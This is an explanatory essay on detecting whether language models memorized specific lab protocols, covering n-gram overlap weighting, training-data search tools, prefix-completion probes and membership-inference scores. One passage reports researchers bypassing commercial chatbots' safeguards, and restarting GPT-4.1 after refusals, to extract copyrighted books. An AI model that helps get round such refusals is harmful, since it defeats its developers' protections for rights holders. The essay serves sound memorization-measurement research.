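N is the number of protocols in a comparison collection that includes the source, d(g) is the number of those protocols that contain the n-gram g, S is the set of the source's n-grams, and x is the output. An n-gram that every protocol contains has a weight of zero. In a collection of 1,000 protocols, an n-gram found in half of them has a weight of 0.69, and one found only in the source has a weight of 6.91. Reproducing "dip you epi" would therefore count about as much as reproducing ten phrases that half of all protocols use.

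The weights depend on which protocols are in the collection. "Sodium acetate, pH 5.2" is probably rare among laboratory protocols in general but routine in ethanol precipitation, so the collection should cover the same procedure. Otherwise, routine phrases could get too much weight. Copies of the source give its unusual phrases too little weight. If five of the 1,000 protocols are copies, the weight of "dip you epi" falls to 5.30, and with enough copies a typing error starts to look like standard practice. The tester should merge copies before counting.

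Long runs are harder to weight by rarity. In a small collection, most five-word runs appear only once, even ones anyone could write, such as "spin at full speed in", so their rarity reflects the size of the collection. Shorter runs or a much larger collection give more reliable weights. Overlapping runs also need merging, because one copied typing error appears in several of them and would otherwise be counted each time.

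*A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) uses the model instead of a collection to measure rarity. It divides the probability of a passage after its original opening by its probability without that opening. Natural-sounding prose tends to get a low ratio, but the passages with high ratios include companies' terms and conditions, which appear word for word on many sites. A kit manual that many laboratories have pasted into their protocols could also get a high ratio, so this method doesn't remove the problem of boilerplate.

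### Searching the whole training data

Everything so far assumes the tester already suspects a source. For models with public training data, a search can cover all the text the model learned from. *Infini-gram* (2024) does this with a suffix array, a list of every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. All occurrences of a phrase sit next to each other in this list, so the program can find and count them without reading the whole text. The index covers 5 trillion tokens.

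*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) builds on this to trace the answers of OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The system searches 3.2 billion documents (4.6 trillion tokens) in about 4.5 seconds for a typical answer. It finds every stretch of the answer that occurs in the training data and isn't part of a longer match. It then keeps the stretches with the rarest words, about 23 for an answer of 458 tokens, and shows up to ten documents for each.

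Liu and colleagues first tried keeping the longest stretches, but this led to less relevant documents. Their measure of rarity multiplies the frequencies of individual tokens across all the training data. This doesn't quite suit protocols, because a word like "microcentrifuge" is rare on the web but common in DNA laboratories, so the tool would tend to keep routine spin steps.

A copied protocol would also be broken up because a match can't continue past a full stop or a new line. A page with one step per line would appear as a series of short matches even if the model had reproduced all of it. A decimal point may count as a full stop too, which would end a match in the middle of "2.5 volumes". The tester should check whether many short matches come from the same document.

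Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document did not necessarily cause the output. In one of their examples, OLMo gives the correct number of ways to choose 4 things from 10, and the line with the answer, 210, appears word for word in the training data. The model may have learned the line or calculated it, and any correct solution in standard notation could match. A correct reagent calculation could match for the same reason.

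Exact search also works poorly on adapted text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on 7-token stretches, but on those longer than 15 tokens it scored roughly 30 to 45 points lower than a rival tool on a measure of how high the true source ranked. Each new name interrupted the match, leaving short fragments that many documents shared. Changed volumes and times would break up matches in a protocol in the same way.

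*SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) offers a way around this. The program represents words as lists of numbers that reflect meaning, and accepts matches with similar, missing or added words. It searches 1.4 trillion tokens in under 0.3 seconds in most cases, and found test questions in training data that exact search had missed. It would probably link the invented spin sentence to the source, since it penalizes a missing word only slightly when the word carries little information. It would also match the invented sentence to many other spin sentences, so soft matching is good for finding candidate sources but poor for choosing between them.

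### How much ordinary output matches existing text

A search of this size always finds some matching text, so the tester needs to know how much overlap to expect. Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, gave everyday writing tasks to chatbots of that year and compared the answers with 10 terabytes of web text. On average, 8% to 15% of an answer consisted of stretches of at least 50 characters that also appeared in the web text. Explanatory writing, which included encyclopedia articles and tutorials, had at least three times as much overlap as creative writing, and a protocol is more like a tutorial than a story.

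Fifty characters is a low threshold for a protocol, since the source's spin sentence alone has 76. Aerni and colleagues found that some matches of this length existed on only a handful of pages, while others were stock phrases. To help separate memorization from chance, they compared the models with people answering the same questions, who usually had no overlap of this length. They also had the models write news articles, and the overlap was almost twice as high for events from before the end of their training as for later events.

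Telling Llama 3.1 models not to reproduce existing text cut their overlap with it from about 16% to about 6%. A prompt can't remove what a model has memorized, so low overlap in one setting doesn't show that the model has memorized nothing.

Later work could search the real training data. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested three open models and measured how often their outputs contained a match of at least 50 tokens. The rate was 0.4% to 0.9% after an ordinary sentence, 1.4% to 2.8% after a sentence close in subject to the training data, and 9.0% to 13.6% after the first 50 tokens of a training document. With no prompt, it reached 41.4% for one model, but the long matches in that case were mostly duplicated boilerplate such as licences, code and templates.

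The prompts in that experiment are a useful baseline because, although none occurred in the training data as a whole sentence, they shared runs of 6.5 to 8 tokens with it on average, and one shared a run of 49. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* measured the effect of length on Wikipedia passages with the open model OLMo 2 32B. When the target was 10 tokens long, the model completed 7.54% of passages from its training data and about 1.8% of comparable passages outside it. By the odds formula, such a match multiplies the odds of membership by about 4. For 50-token targets, Barmina and colleagues cite rates of 0.74% and 0.02%, a factor of 37. Longer matches are therefore much better evidence, but a test that requires 50 tokens will find very few members. No one has measured either factor on protocols, where standard steps could make the factor for 50 tokens far smaller.

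*Mimir* (2026) uses the same method to audit a model with fewer than 2 billion parameters. Ordinary prompts led to a match of 50 tokens or more only twice, once in each of two collections. The paper reports these matches as tiny percentages of the training documents, which number in the tens of millions in one case, so the figures can't be compared with percentages of outputs.

A user who wants a protocol usually names the procedure, and may name the author or the kit, without quoting any text. Barmina and colleagues did not test prompts of this type, which is the most relevant gap for protocols. They expect such prompts to fall between their ordinary sentences and their quoted openings. The *BioPlanner* prompt was of this type, and its description refers the reader to the OpenWetWare website.

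*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) used a design that would suit this comparison. Several GPT models received the title and abstract of a real research paper and wrote their own versions. The researchers counted the runs of 8 and 13 words that each version shared with the rest of the original, excluding any that also appeared in the abstract. They repeated the count against a different paper to measure chance overlap. The longest shared runs were entries from standard reference lists, and older papers that the models had probably trained on showed no more overlap than the others. For protocols, the baseline should be another protocol for the same procedure, because an unrelated one would share too little text and make ordinary boilerplate look memorized.

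### One protocol on several sites

Even a perfect match may not identify the page a model learned from. The protocols.io entry, OpenWetWare's *Ethanol precipitation of nucleic acids (Eppendorf tubes)* (2015), links to a page on OpenWetWare, a wiki where biologists share methods. OpenWetWare created the entry in August 2014, but the wiki page, *Ethanol precipitation of nucleic acids*, has a comment from October 2009 and contains the same spin sentence and user notes. A second wiki version, *Ethanol precipitation of nucleic acids protocol*, keeps the notes but rewords the steps.

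The 2010 iGEM page also has the spin sentence and part of Kathleen's note, without her name. Etchevers (2020) posted another version, *Ethanol precipitation of nucleic acids (microcentrifuge tubes)*, on protocols.io and credited Jakob Suckale with writing the original for OpenWetWare in the early 2000s.

Copies of the text don't weaken the case that a model memorized it, since memorizing any copy counts, but they affect what a tester can conclude about the training data. A model could still reproduce Kathleen's advice even if its developer had removed protocols.io from the data. A tester who mistook the iGEM page for an independent comparison protocol would conclude that unrelated authors write the same 29-word sentence about freezing times, and would discard some of the best evidence of memorization as boilerplate.

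Small differences between the copies can sometimes narrow down the source. The iGEM page and the older wiki page include advice to mark the edge of the tube where the pellet will form, but the protocols.io entry doesn't. If an output included this advice in the same words, next to the spin sentence, that would point to one of those two pages or a copy of one. If it also included a signature from Kathleen, that would be evidence against the iGEM page as the source.

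### Copying from a page the model has just read

Many current systems search the web or a database before they answer, so a match may have nothing to do with training. *BioMARS 2.0* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robotic laboratory system designed to work this way. The system finds a suitable article, extracts the operations, recipes and times with supporting quotations, and writes a protocol that links each step to its source. Finally, it checks for missing steps and inconsistent numbers.

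In one example, the system's protocol grows mouse retinal cells at 5% oxygen for the first ten days and at 20% after that. If a model produced such specific values without any documents, a tester might suspect memorization. Here the model was given the article, and for such a system a close match with the source is a sign that it worked. Qiu and colleagues compared their system with a simpler search-based one on 47 tasks with four models, and their system's expert-reviewed scores were 14.5% to 20.9% higher on average. They attribute the gain to keeping more of the experimental detail.

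*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* includes an extreme version of this situation, in which a chat model was asked to repeat passages given to it. The model repeated passages from its training data and passages it had never seen (3,000 of each) at equal rates, so a successful repetition was not evidence of memorization.

The simplest precaution is to turn off search and give the model no documents. Where that isn't possible, the tester needs a log of every page the system retrieved, and can leave out any phrase that appears in those pages. This filter has to allow for differences in formatting. In the experiment with research papers, GPT-4o had slightly more overlap than the other models, probably because it had closely copied the abstract from its prompt. The filter missed those phrases because the PDF of the original had different line breaks and hyphens.

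If the log shows that the system opened the source protocol itself, the filter removes nearly all the evidence. The model may have memorized the page as well as read it, but the overlap test can't be used to determine whether it did. Protocols.io lets AI systems retrieve its public protocols, so systems could often open the source when answering questions about published methods.

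## Prefix completion: an experiment that removed the text and retrained the model

A model may have memorized a protocol and still write little of it when asked for the procedure. In a prefix-completion probe, the tester gives the model a stronger cue, the opening of the text (the prefix), and compares what it writes next with the real continuation (the suffix). The prefix and suffix are usually 50 tokens each, about the length of one protocol step.

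### Exact and near matches

The strictest rule counts only a suffix that matches token for token. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) also define a looser rule based on edit distance. This is the number of token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the model's continuation into the real one, divided by the length of the longer of the two. In some experiments, they accepted any continuation more than 90% similar to the real one.

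That cutoff is risky for protocols. The spin step in the ethanol precipitation protocol has 14 words and ends "for 30 minutes". An otherwise identical continuation that ends "for 20 minutes" has a word-level edit distance of 1/14, or 7%, and passes. The different time could be a small slip in recitation, which a tester may want to accept, but it's also what one would expect from an author who had never seen the source. As with overlap, it's safer to compare the words and the numbers separately.

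### One continuation or many

Most published figures come from greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs the most likely next token. The same prefix then always leads to the same continuation, and one wrong token makes the probe fail. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Pythia 12B, an open model from 2023. With greedy decoding, the model reproduced the first 36 tokens of a 50-token suffix, but the correct next token was only the second most likely, so the output diverged from the original. When the researchers instead sampled each token from the 40 most likely, weighted by probability, the model had a 16.2% chance of producing the exact suffix.

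If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If a model has a 16.2% chance of producing the text on each attempt, 14 attempts give a 90% chance of seeing it at least once. At 0.1%, the threshold that Cooper and colleagues used for novels, it takes about 2,300 attempts. A tester who can see token probabilities doesn't need to sample, because one pass through the text gives the model's chance of producing it.

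On 10,000 emails from the training data of Pythia 2.8B, greedy decoding recovered 1.3%, while unlimited sampling would have recovered up to 9.04%. More attempts also make the model more likely to produce a text it never saw by chance, so Hayes and colleagues repeated the measurement on emails from outside the training data. They counted an email as recovered if it had at least a 10% chance of appearing within a given number of attempts. The recovery rate for these emails stayed near zero up to 50,000 attempts and below 1% after that. Emails vary much more than wash steps do, so testers can't assume the same gap between training text and unseen text for protocols.

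Greedy decoding could easily miss a memorized protocol. If the source says "full speed" and the model gives a slightly higher probability to "12,000 g", the continuation departs from the source there, even if the model would have reproduced the rest after "full speed".

### Prefix length

Cooper and colleagues varied the prefix length from 25 to 800 tokens. Llama 3.1 70B reproduced more memorized text when given longer prefixes, although the gains tapered off and parts of some books never appeared. Longer prefixes produced no new false alarms on a novel the model had never seen.

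An 800-token prefix makes the next sentence easier to predict in a protocol than in a novel. By the middle of the page, the protocol's author has listed the reagents, the starting volume and the type of tube, and a competent model can work out much of what comes next without having memorized it. Longer prefixes will therefore probably raise the false positive rate on protocols, so the tester should use the same prefix length for the comparison protocols.

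### Naming the source

Chatbots need an instruction as well as a prefix, and the instruction can name the source. Golchin and Surdeanu (2023), in *Time Travel in LLMs*, tested this on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the guided instruction, they named the dataset an item came from and asked for the exact continuation, while in the general instruction they asked only for a suitable continuation. In one item, a cat runs up a tree and waits at the top. With the guided instruction, GPT-4 wrote the dataset's next sentence exactly: "The cat waited at the top." With the general instruction, it wrote a longer sentence of its own.

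The researchers sampled ten items from each part of a dataset and called that part contaminated if the model produced one exact match or two near matches. When GPT-4 did the scoring, its verdicts agreed with those of human experts in all 14 cases where GPT-4 was the model being tested and in 13 of 14 where GPT-3.5 was. The experts applied the same rule to the same kind of output, so this agreement mostly shows that the scoring was reliable and doesn't establish what was in the training data. As a better check, the researchers deliberately trained GPT-3.5 on parts of three datasets, and the probe then found exact copies from all three.

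The cat sentence is weak evidence of memorization in any case. In that dataset, the second sentence typically repeats part of the first with a noun in place of the pronoun, so a model that had learned the format could have produced the cat sentence without having memorized the item.

For the ethanol precipitation protocol, a tester could name the protocols.io page in one prompt and leave it out of another. If the model completes a wash step both times, the step is probably boilerplate. A user's note that appears only when the prompt names the page is better evidence of memorization. The name may also lead the model to imitate the site's usual layout and phrasing, so the comparison protocols should come from the same site.

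### Deleting the text and training again

When a model completes a passage from its prefix, it seems to have trained on that text. To test this, Liu and colleagues removed the text from the training data and retrained the model. They used the design of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, in four sizes up to 2.8 billion parameters, and trained each on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages.

They then gave each model the first 25 tokens of every document in its training data, and kept the sequences for which greedy decoding produced the next 25 tokens exactly. The largest model completed 175,813 sequences. The researchers deleted these 50-token sequences wherever they occurred in the data and trained a new model from scratch. In stricter versions of the experiment, they also deleted any 50-token stretch that shared a run of 20, 10 or 5 tokens with one of the sequences. The table shows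 what share of the deleted sequences the new models still completed.

| Parameters | Sequences first completed | Exact copies deleted | 20-token runs deleted | 10-token runs deleted | 5-token runs deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 billion | 76,648 | 47.9% | 9.8% | 4.0% | 1.8% |
| 0.8 billion | 116,270 | 40.1% | 9.2% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| 1.6 billion | 151,598 | 40.1% | 8.0% | 2.6% | 1.1% |
| 2.8 billion | 175,813 | 40.7% | 8.7% | 2.5% | 1.0% |

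After exact deletion, the largest model still completed about 71,500 sequences that were no longer in its data. Deleting everything that shared a 10-token run lowered the share completed to 2.5% and removed less than 2% of the training text. The 5-token filter removed about 31%, so the models in the last column trained on much less text.

The 40% figure means that, among texts a model can complete, many completions don't depend on any one exact copy of the text. It isn't a false positive rate for typical unseen texts, because a model had already completed every sequence in the experiment.

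### Why the deleted text came back

Near-duplicates explain many of the passages the model could still complete after retraining. One was from the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution. Deleting exact copies left versions in which someone had dropped a few words or split "wherein" in two, and the model could learn the passage from those. Liu and colleagues searched the training data for near-duplicates of a few randomly chosen passages that the model could still complete, and found some for each.

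Likewise, deleting the protocols.io entry for ethanol precipitation would leave the copies on other sites, and a new model could still learn the users' notes from them.

Other texts that the retrained model could still complete shared only shorter runs of text with the remaining data. Many pages on one website had the same sentences with a different topic filled in. A model can learn the fixed words from the other pages and copy the topic from the prefix. Protocols written from a kit manual are much the same. A model trained on a page about extracting DNA from blood might complete a page about leaves that was not in its training data, because only the sample name and a volume or two differ.

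The strictest filter left mostly predictable text, such as the alphabet, the ten times table and lists of consecutive dates. Protocols contain similar patterns. A dilution series runs 1:10, 1:100, 1:1,000, the wells of a plate are listed in order, and a second wash often repeats the first. A model can continue any of these without having seen the protocol or a copy of it.

Among the texts that the models still completed after removal and retraining, Liu and colleagues found none that seemed to need more invention than this. But their models were tiny by current standards. A model that has learned far more chemistry will correctly predict far more of a protocol, so their 1% can't be used as an upper limit for today's models.

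In a second set of experiments, the researchers tried to teach models a text without ever showing it whole. They took recent texts of about 1,000 characters and created up to 2,000 damaged versions of each. One method replaced about half the tokens with random ones, in different places each time. After further training on these versions, even a model with 0.5 billion parameters could complete the original word for word. Another method, cutting the text into small pieces, mostly failed.

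Adapted protocols are a mild, naturally occurring version of the first method, since each laboratory changes different words and numbers. A model could in principle recover the shared original from enough of them. But few protocols have close to 2,000 variants, and the experiment doesn't show how many a model needs.

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* disputes that such results make completion unreliable as evidence. It counts near-duplicates as training data because the model has seen their content. For other texts, it requires the model to assign a higher probability than it assigns to comparable texts from outside the training data. The argument is convincing for near-duplicates, but for predictable text it works only if the comparison texts are equally predictable.

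### How predictable is the rest?

The probability of a whole continuation is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The table shows how quickly that probability falls for a model that has never seen the source. The average in the first column is the geometric mean.

| Average probability per token | Chance of an exact 25-token continuation | Chance of an exact 50-token continuation |
|---|---|---|
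| 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.005 |
| 0.3 | about 10⁻¹³ | about 10⁻²⁶ |

A standard wash step might be in the top row, because most of the wording after "add 70% ethanol" is conventional. Suppose a model that had memorized the source would always reproduce it. By the odds formula in the first section, one matching sampled completion of 25 tokens then multiplies the odds of memorization by 1/0.47, or about 2.1. This raises a 50% probability to 68%. In the middle row, the factor is 14 and the probability rises to 93%.

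An odd remark belongs in the bottom row. Chance is no longer a serious explanation there, though a factor of 10¹³ shouldn't be taken literally, because it's far more likely that the tester has overlooked a copy of the remark somewhere.

One unlikely token can move a routine step a long way down the table. If 24 tokens each have a probability of 0.97 and a 25th, an unusual volume, has a probability of 0.001, the whole continuation has a probability of about 0.0005. A model that completes a wash step with the correct unusual number therefore gives good evidence of memorization, unless the number follows from the prefix.

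These figures apply to random sampling. Under greedy decoding, the model picks a token with a probability of 0.3 if every alternative is less likely, so the tester can't determine from a greedy match alone which row applies. For a 50-token suffix, the 0.1% threshold used for novels corresponds to an average probability of 0.87 per token, and a step made of boilerplate could reach that without any memorization. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) calls the threshold very conservative, which is fair for books.

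Comparison protocols can replace the guesswork. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* describes a test that ranks the text's score among the scores of N comparable texts from outside the training data:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of comparison texts that score at least as high}}{N + 1}$$

With 99 comparison protocols, a text that outscores all of them gets a p-value of 1/100. Flagging only such texts keeps the false positive rate at or below 1%, no matter why unseen protocols score well. With 19 comparison protocols, the lowest rate the test can guarantee is 5%. The guarantee fails if the comparison protocols differ from the suspected one in ways that affect the score, for instance if they come from a site with a less rigid layout.

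Many published figures lack this check. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* criticizes a study of book extraction for reporting how much of each book it recovered without running the same procedure on unseen books, so readers can't tell how much of the recovered text is a false positive. Testing the same text on a model that wasn't trained on it is a weaker substitute.

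### Where to cut a protocol

The best place to end the prefix is just before a distinctive span. In the ethanol precipitation protocol, the prefix could stop before Jasu's tip, so that the model has to produce the words "liquid nitrogen" itself. If the prefix already mentions liquid nitrogen, a sensible continuation is only weak evidence of memorization.

The prefix must also identify the source. Thousands of protocols include adding salt and ethanol and putting the tube in the freezer. If the prefix contains only those steps, a model that had memorized the source might continue with a different protocol, and the probe would miss the memorization. A sentence or two in the source's own wording makes the prefix more specific.

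Some places are bad for the opposite reason, because any competent model would succeed there:

- between two washes with the same instructions
- inside a numbered series, such as a set of dilutions
- before a volume that the model can calculate from the prefix
- near the top of the page, where the title and the site's standard text are

The last of these probably affected the results of Liu and colleagues, who tested only the openings of documents. Several of the texts that their retrained model still completed were web page headers that repeated a title from the prefix.

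A tester could try every cut position instead of choosing one. Cooper and colleagues did this with novels, moving the cut forward 10 characters at a time to find memorized stretches that a single cut would miss. On a protocol of average length, this gives about 200 overlapping probes. If each probe has a 1% false positive rate, a protocol outside the model's training data will produce two false alarms on average. The tester should either fix a few cuts in advance or compare each protocol's best score with the best scores from the comparison protocols.

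### Scoring many samples from text alone

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) introduced the N-Gram Coverage Attack, which does not need token probabilities. The attack gives the model the first half of a text, collects 50 to 100 continuations, and measures how much of the real second half appears in each one as matching runs of words. It then combines the scores, for example by taking the highest, and classes a text with a high combined score as likely to have been in the model's training data.

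The table gives results for OpenAI models that are now outdated. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen member ranks above a randomly chosen non-member, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Members and non-members | GPT-3.5 models | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous books and books published after 2023 | 0.84–0.91 | not tested | not tested |
| Wikipedia articles from before 2017 and after March 2024 | 0.65–0.68 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
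| Old and new versions of the same Wikipedia summaries | 0.58–0.64 | 0.57 | 0.55 |

In the first two rows, the members and non-members come from different years and cover different subjects. A model may do better on the older texts simply because it knows more about their subjects. Most of that difference is gone in the third row, and the method loses most of its success there. Testing protocols is most like the third row, because a tester often has to tell a published version from a slightly edited one.

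Whether newer models resist the method better depends on which texts one uses. The third row fits the paper's conclusion that they do, but in the second row GPT-4 and GPT-4o were much easier to test than GPT-3.5.

Taking the highest of many scores is also a problem for protocols. The paper recommends it on the grounds that models are unlikely to reproduce non-members accurately, which is a reasonable assumption for a novel. But if a model that has never seen a protocol has a 7% chance of writing its 25-token wash step exactly, there is a 97% chance that at least one of 50 samples contains that step. The average score, or the share of samples with a distinctive span, would be safer.

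### Asking commercial models to continue

For years it was unclear how well the probe would work on chatbots. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried it on four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book, asked for the exact continuation and then kept asking for more. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words.

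Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 reproduced 76.8% and 70.3% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* when simply asked. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did not comply at first. After the researchers bypassed the safeguards, Claude reproduced 95.8% of the book, while GPT-4.1 reproduced 4.0% and refused to continue after the first chapter. The probe failed on all four models for a novel published in July 2025, after their training data ended. For most of the other books, the models reproduced 10% or less.

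Similar recall affects programming tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every frontier model tested could reproduce the original bug fix or exact problem details for some of the benchmark's tasks.

The 100-word rule makes false alarms very unlikely for novels, but it would miss most of what matters in a protocol. An average step has about 39 words, so a passage would have to span two or three steps to count, and Jasu's tip could never count by itself. The rule also joins matching passages across small gaps, so a protocol with a few changed volumes could still count as a near-exact copy.

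Ahmed and colleagues also saw a kind of recall that their score does not measure. When asked to continue *A Game of Thrones*, GPT-4.1 wrote new sentences about the same characters and events, and scored zero. A model that gave every quantity from a published protocol in different words would also score zero on the probe.

### When the probe fails

A model may fail to complete a protocol because it never trained on the text, trained on it without memorizing it, or memorized it but recites it only after a different prefix. The developer of a commercial model may also have blocked it from reciting memorized text.

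In the book experiments, Gemini's service sometimes returned an empty reply with a notice about reciting copyrighted material, and GPT-4.1 refused some requests but later accepted identical ones. By restarting GPT-4.1 at the beginning of each chapter, the researchers could look for memorized text beyond the point where it had refused to continue. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence of what the model has stored. Golchin and Surdeanu had the same problem in 2023 with an older method, which asked a chatbot to recite the first items of a dataset. It labeled every dataset "suspicious" for GPT-4, probably because of safety filters, so it couldn't separate the contaminated datasets from the rest.

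The odds formula also works for failures, with the probability of failing in place of the probability of a flag. Suppose the probe fails on 99% of protocols that a model hasn't memorized. On an open model without filters, it might fail on only 10% of those the model has memorized, so a failure would lower a 50% probability of memorization to about 9%. If refusals and filters raise that 10% to 80%, a failure would lower the 50% probability only to about 45%.

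Even without filters, a model can memorize text that testers will never see it write. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* found that 50-token book passages could count as memorized by Llama 3.1 70B at probabilities between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, because passages from comparable unseen books had even lower probabilities. No practical amount of sampling would produce such a passage, so only a tester with access to token probabilities could detect that it was memorized.

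A system may also refuse to continue a protocol because of restrictions on biology that are unrelated to copying, so testers should count refusals and empty replies separately from wrong continuations. They can also ask the system to continue a harmless text it has almost certainly memorized, such as a famous speech. If it doesn't complete that either, its failure to complete the protocol is very weak evidence that the protocol wasn't memorized.

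## Membership inference on biomedical papers

The completion probe can miss a memorized protocol if a filter blocks the text or the tester picks the wrong opening. In membership inference, the tester supplies the whole protocol and reads the probability the model gives to each token, so the model doesn't have to write anything. Training lowers a model's loss on the texts it learns from, so a protocol should have a lower loss if it was in the training data than if it had been left out.

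The tester can measure the model's loss on a page, but not the loss it would have had without training on that page, because nobody has trained that version of the model. Most membership scores estimate this second loss. The estimate is hard to make for protocols, since a page can have a low loss either because the model trained on it or because most laboratories write the same thing.

Researchers call these tests attacks because they come from privacy research, where the worry is that an outsider could find out whether someone's record was in the training data.

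### Six ways to score a text

The simplest score is the loss itself, L(x), and the tester flags every text whose loss is below a cutoff. This assumes that all texts would have had the same loss if the model had not trained on them. Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) point out in *LLM Dataset Inference* that this method produces many false positives, because simple, predictable text has a low loss even if the model never trained on it. Boilerplate is simple and predictable, so it is prone to these false positives.

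A second score divides the loss by the size of the text after compression with zlib, a common compression program:

$$s_{\text{zlib}}(x) = \frac{L(x)}{\text{zlib}(x)}$$

Here zlib(x) is the compressed size of the text in bytes. Repetitive text compresses well, which makes the denominator small and the score high, so the text looks less like training data. This corrects for repetition such as three identical washes in one protocol. But zlib only detects repetition within the text, so a standard spin step that appears once gets almost no correction, even though thousands of other protocols contain it. Longer texts also have more bytes and therefore lower scores, so the protocols should be of similar length.

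The reference score subtracts the loss of a second model:

$$s_{\text{ref}}(x) = L_{\text{model}}(x) - L_{\text{ref}}(x)$$

Ideally, the second model was trained on similar texts but not on x. If both models predict x equally well, the difference is near zero and x was probably easy to predict.

The neighbourhood score compares the text with n slightly altered versions of itself:

$$s_{\text{nbr}}(x) = L(x) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\tilde{x}_i)$$

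Another language model makes these neighbours by replacing a few words of the original with plausible alternatives. If the loss is much lower on the original than on its neighbours, this suggests that the model being tested learned that exact wording. But protocols often use standard wording, which tends to have a lower loss anyway. Any competent model gives "wash with 70% ethanol" a lower loss than "rinse with 70% methanol", even in a protocol it has never seen.

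Min-K% uses only the K% of tokens to which the model gave the lowest probabilities. If S is this set of tokens, the score is

$$s_{\text{min}}(x) = -\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t \in S} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Min-K% Prob is based on the idea that unseen text usually contains a few very unlikely tokens, and that training on the text would have made them more likely. Suppose a step from an unseen protocol has eight tokens with a probability of 0.95 and two with 0.3, while a step from a training protocol has eight with 0.5 and two with 0.4. The average losses over all ten tokens are 0.28 and 0.74, so the unseen step is wrongly ranked as more likely to be training text. With K set to 20, only the two least likely tokens in each step count, so the averages become 1.20 and 0.92 and the training step is ranked first.

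Membership tests that score a text by its least likely tokens partly suit protocols, because those tokens tend to be quantities, sample names and odd remarks. But a page made up entirely of boilerplate has few unlikely tokens, so it looks like training data even if the model was not trained on it.

Its successor, Min-K%++, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, also takes account of the other tokens the model could have chosen. It rescales each token's log probability:

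$$z_t = \frac{\log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}) - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

The terms μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log probability over all possible next tokens, weighted by the model's probability for each token. The score is the average of the lowest K% of the per-token values, and a high score suggests membership.

For example, suppose the model gives "ethanol" a probability of 0.9 and "isopropanol" 0.1, and the text contains "isopropanol". That token scores −3.0. Now suppose the text contains a volume that also has a probability of 0.1, but the model spread its probability over eleven volumes, with two at 0.2, three at 0.1 and six at 0.05. The volume scores only about −0.1, because none of the options was very likely.

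### Two invented protocols

The following invented numbers are for two protocols. The first consists of boilerplate and the second is full of distinctive spans. Only the second was in the training data.

| | Boilerplate, non-member | Distinctive, member |
|---|---|---|
| Model's loss | 0.90 | 2.80 |
| Loss of a good reference model | 0.95 | 3.40 |
| Difference | −0.05 | −0.60 |
| Loss of a reference model that trained on the distinctive protocol | 0.95 | 2.80 |
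| Difference | −0.05 | 0.00 |

The boilerplate protocol was not in the training data, but its loss is much lower than that of the distinctive protocol, which was. Any loss cutoff that flags the distinctive protocol therefore also flags the boilerplate. Subtracting the reference model's loss from each ranks the distinctive protocol as the more likely member. On average, the model gives each token of the distinctive protocol 1.8 times the probability that the reference model does, compared with 1.05 times for the boilerplate.

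If the reference model also trained on the distinctive protocol, the boilerplate protocol ranks first again. A copy on another website would be enough to cause this. Duan and colleagues note that such overlap is hard to avoid because developers tend to collect all the web text they can.

A reference model trained on no laboratory text fails in a different way. If its losses are 4.0 on the boilerplate and 5.0 on the distinctive protocol, the differences are −3.1 and −2.2. The boilerplate again looks more like training data, this time because the model being tested has learned standard practice and the reference model hasn't. A good reference model for protocols would need to be trained on many of them, but not on the suspected one or its copies.

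### AUC and the true positive rate

Researchers compare scores by applying them to texts whose membership they know. They usually summarize the results with the AUC (area under the curve), the same ranking score as in the table for the N-Gram Coverage Attack. An AUC of 0.56 means that a member ranks above a non-member in 56 of every 100 random pairs, compared with 50 for guessing.

The AUC averages over all cutoffs, including ones that no careful tester would use. The true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate is more practical. The tester sets the cutoff so that the test flags 1% of non-members, then measures the share of members it flags. Dividing that share by 1% gives the factor in the odds formula from the first section. If a test flags 30% of members at this cutoff, a flag multiplies the odds of membership by 30.

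Like the completion probe, this method requires at least about 100 comparison protocols, and with only that many, the cutoff depends on a single protocol.

### Five attacks on PubMed Central

In 2024, Duan and colleagues tested the first five scores on the Pythia models, trained on the Pile. They took 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members from each type of text, including biomedical papers from the PubMed Central archive. Because the non-members came from the Pile's own test set, the two groups had the same sources and dates.

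For biomedical papers, the AUC ranged from 0.485 to 0.559 across the five attacks and six model sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. At a 1% false positive rate, the attacks identified between 0.1% and 1.6% of members. At the highest of these rates, a positive result multiplies the odds of membership by only 1.6, which raises a 50% probability to 62%.

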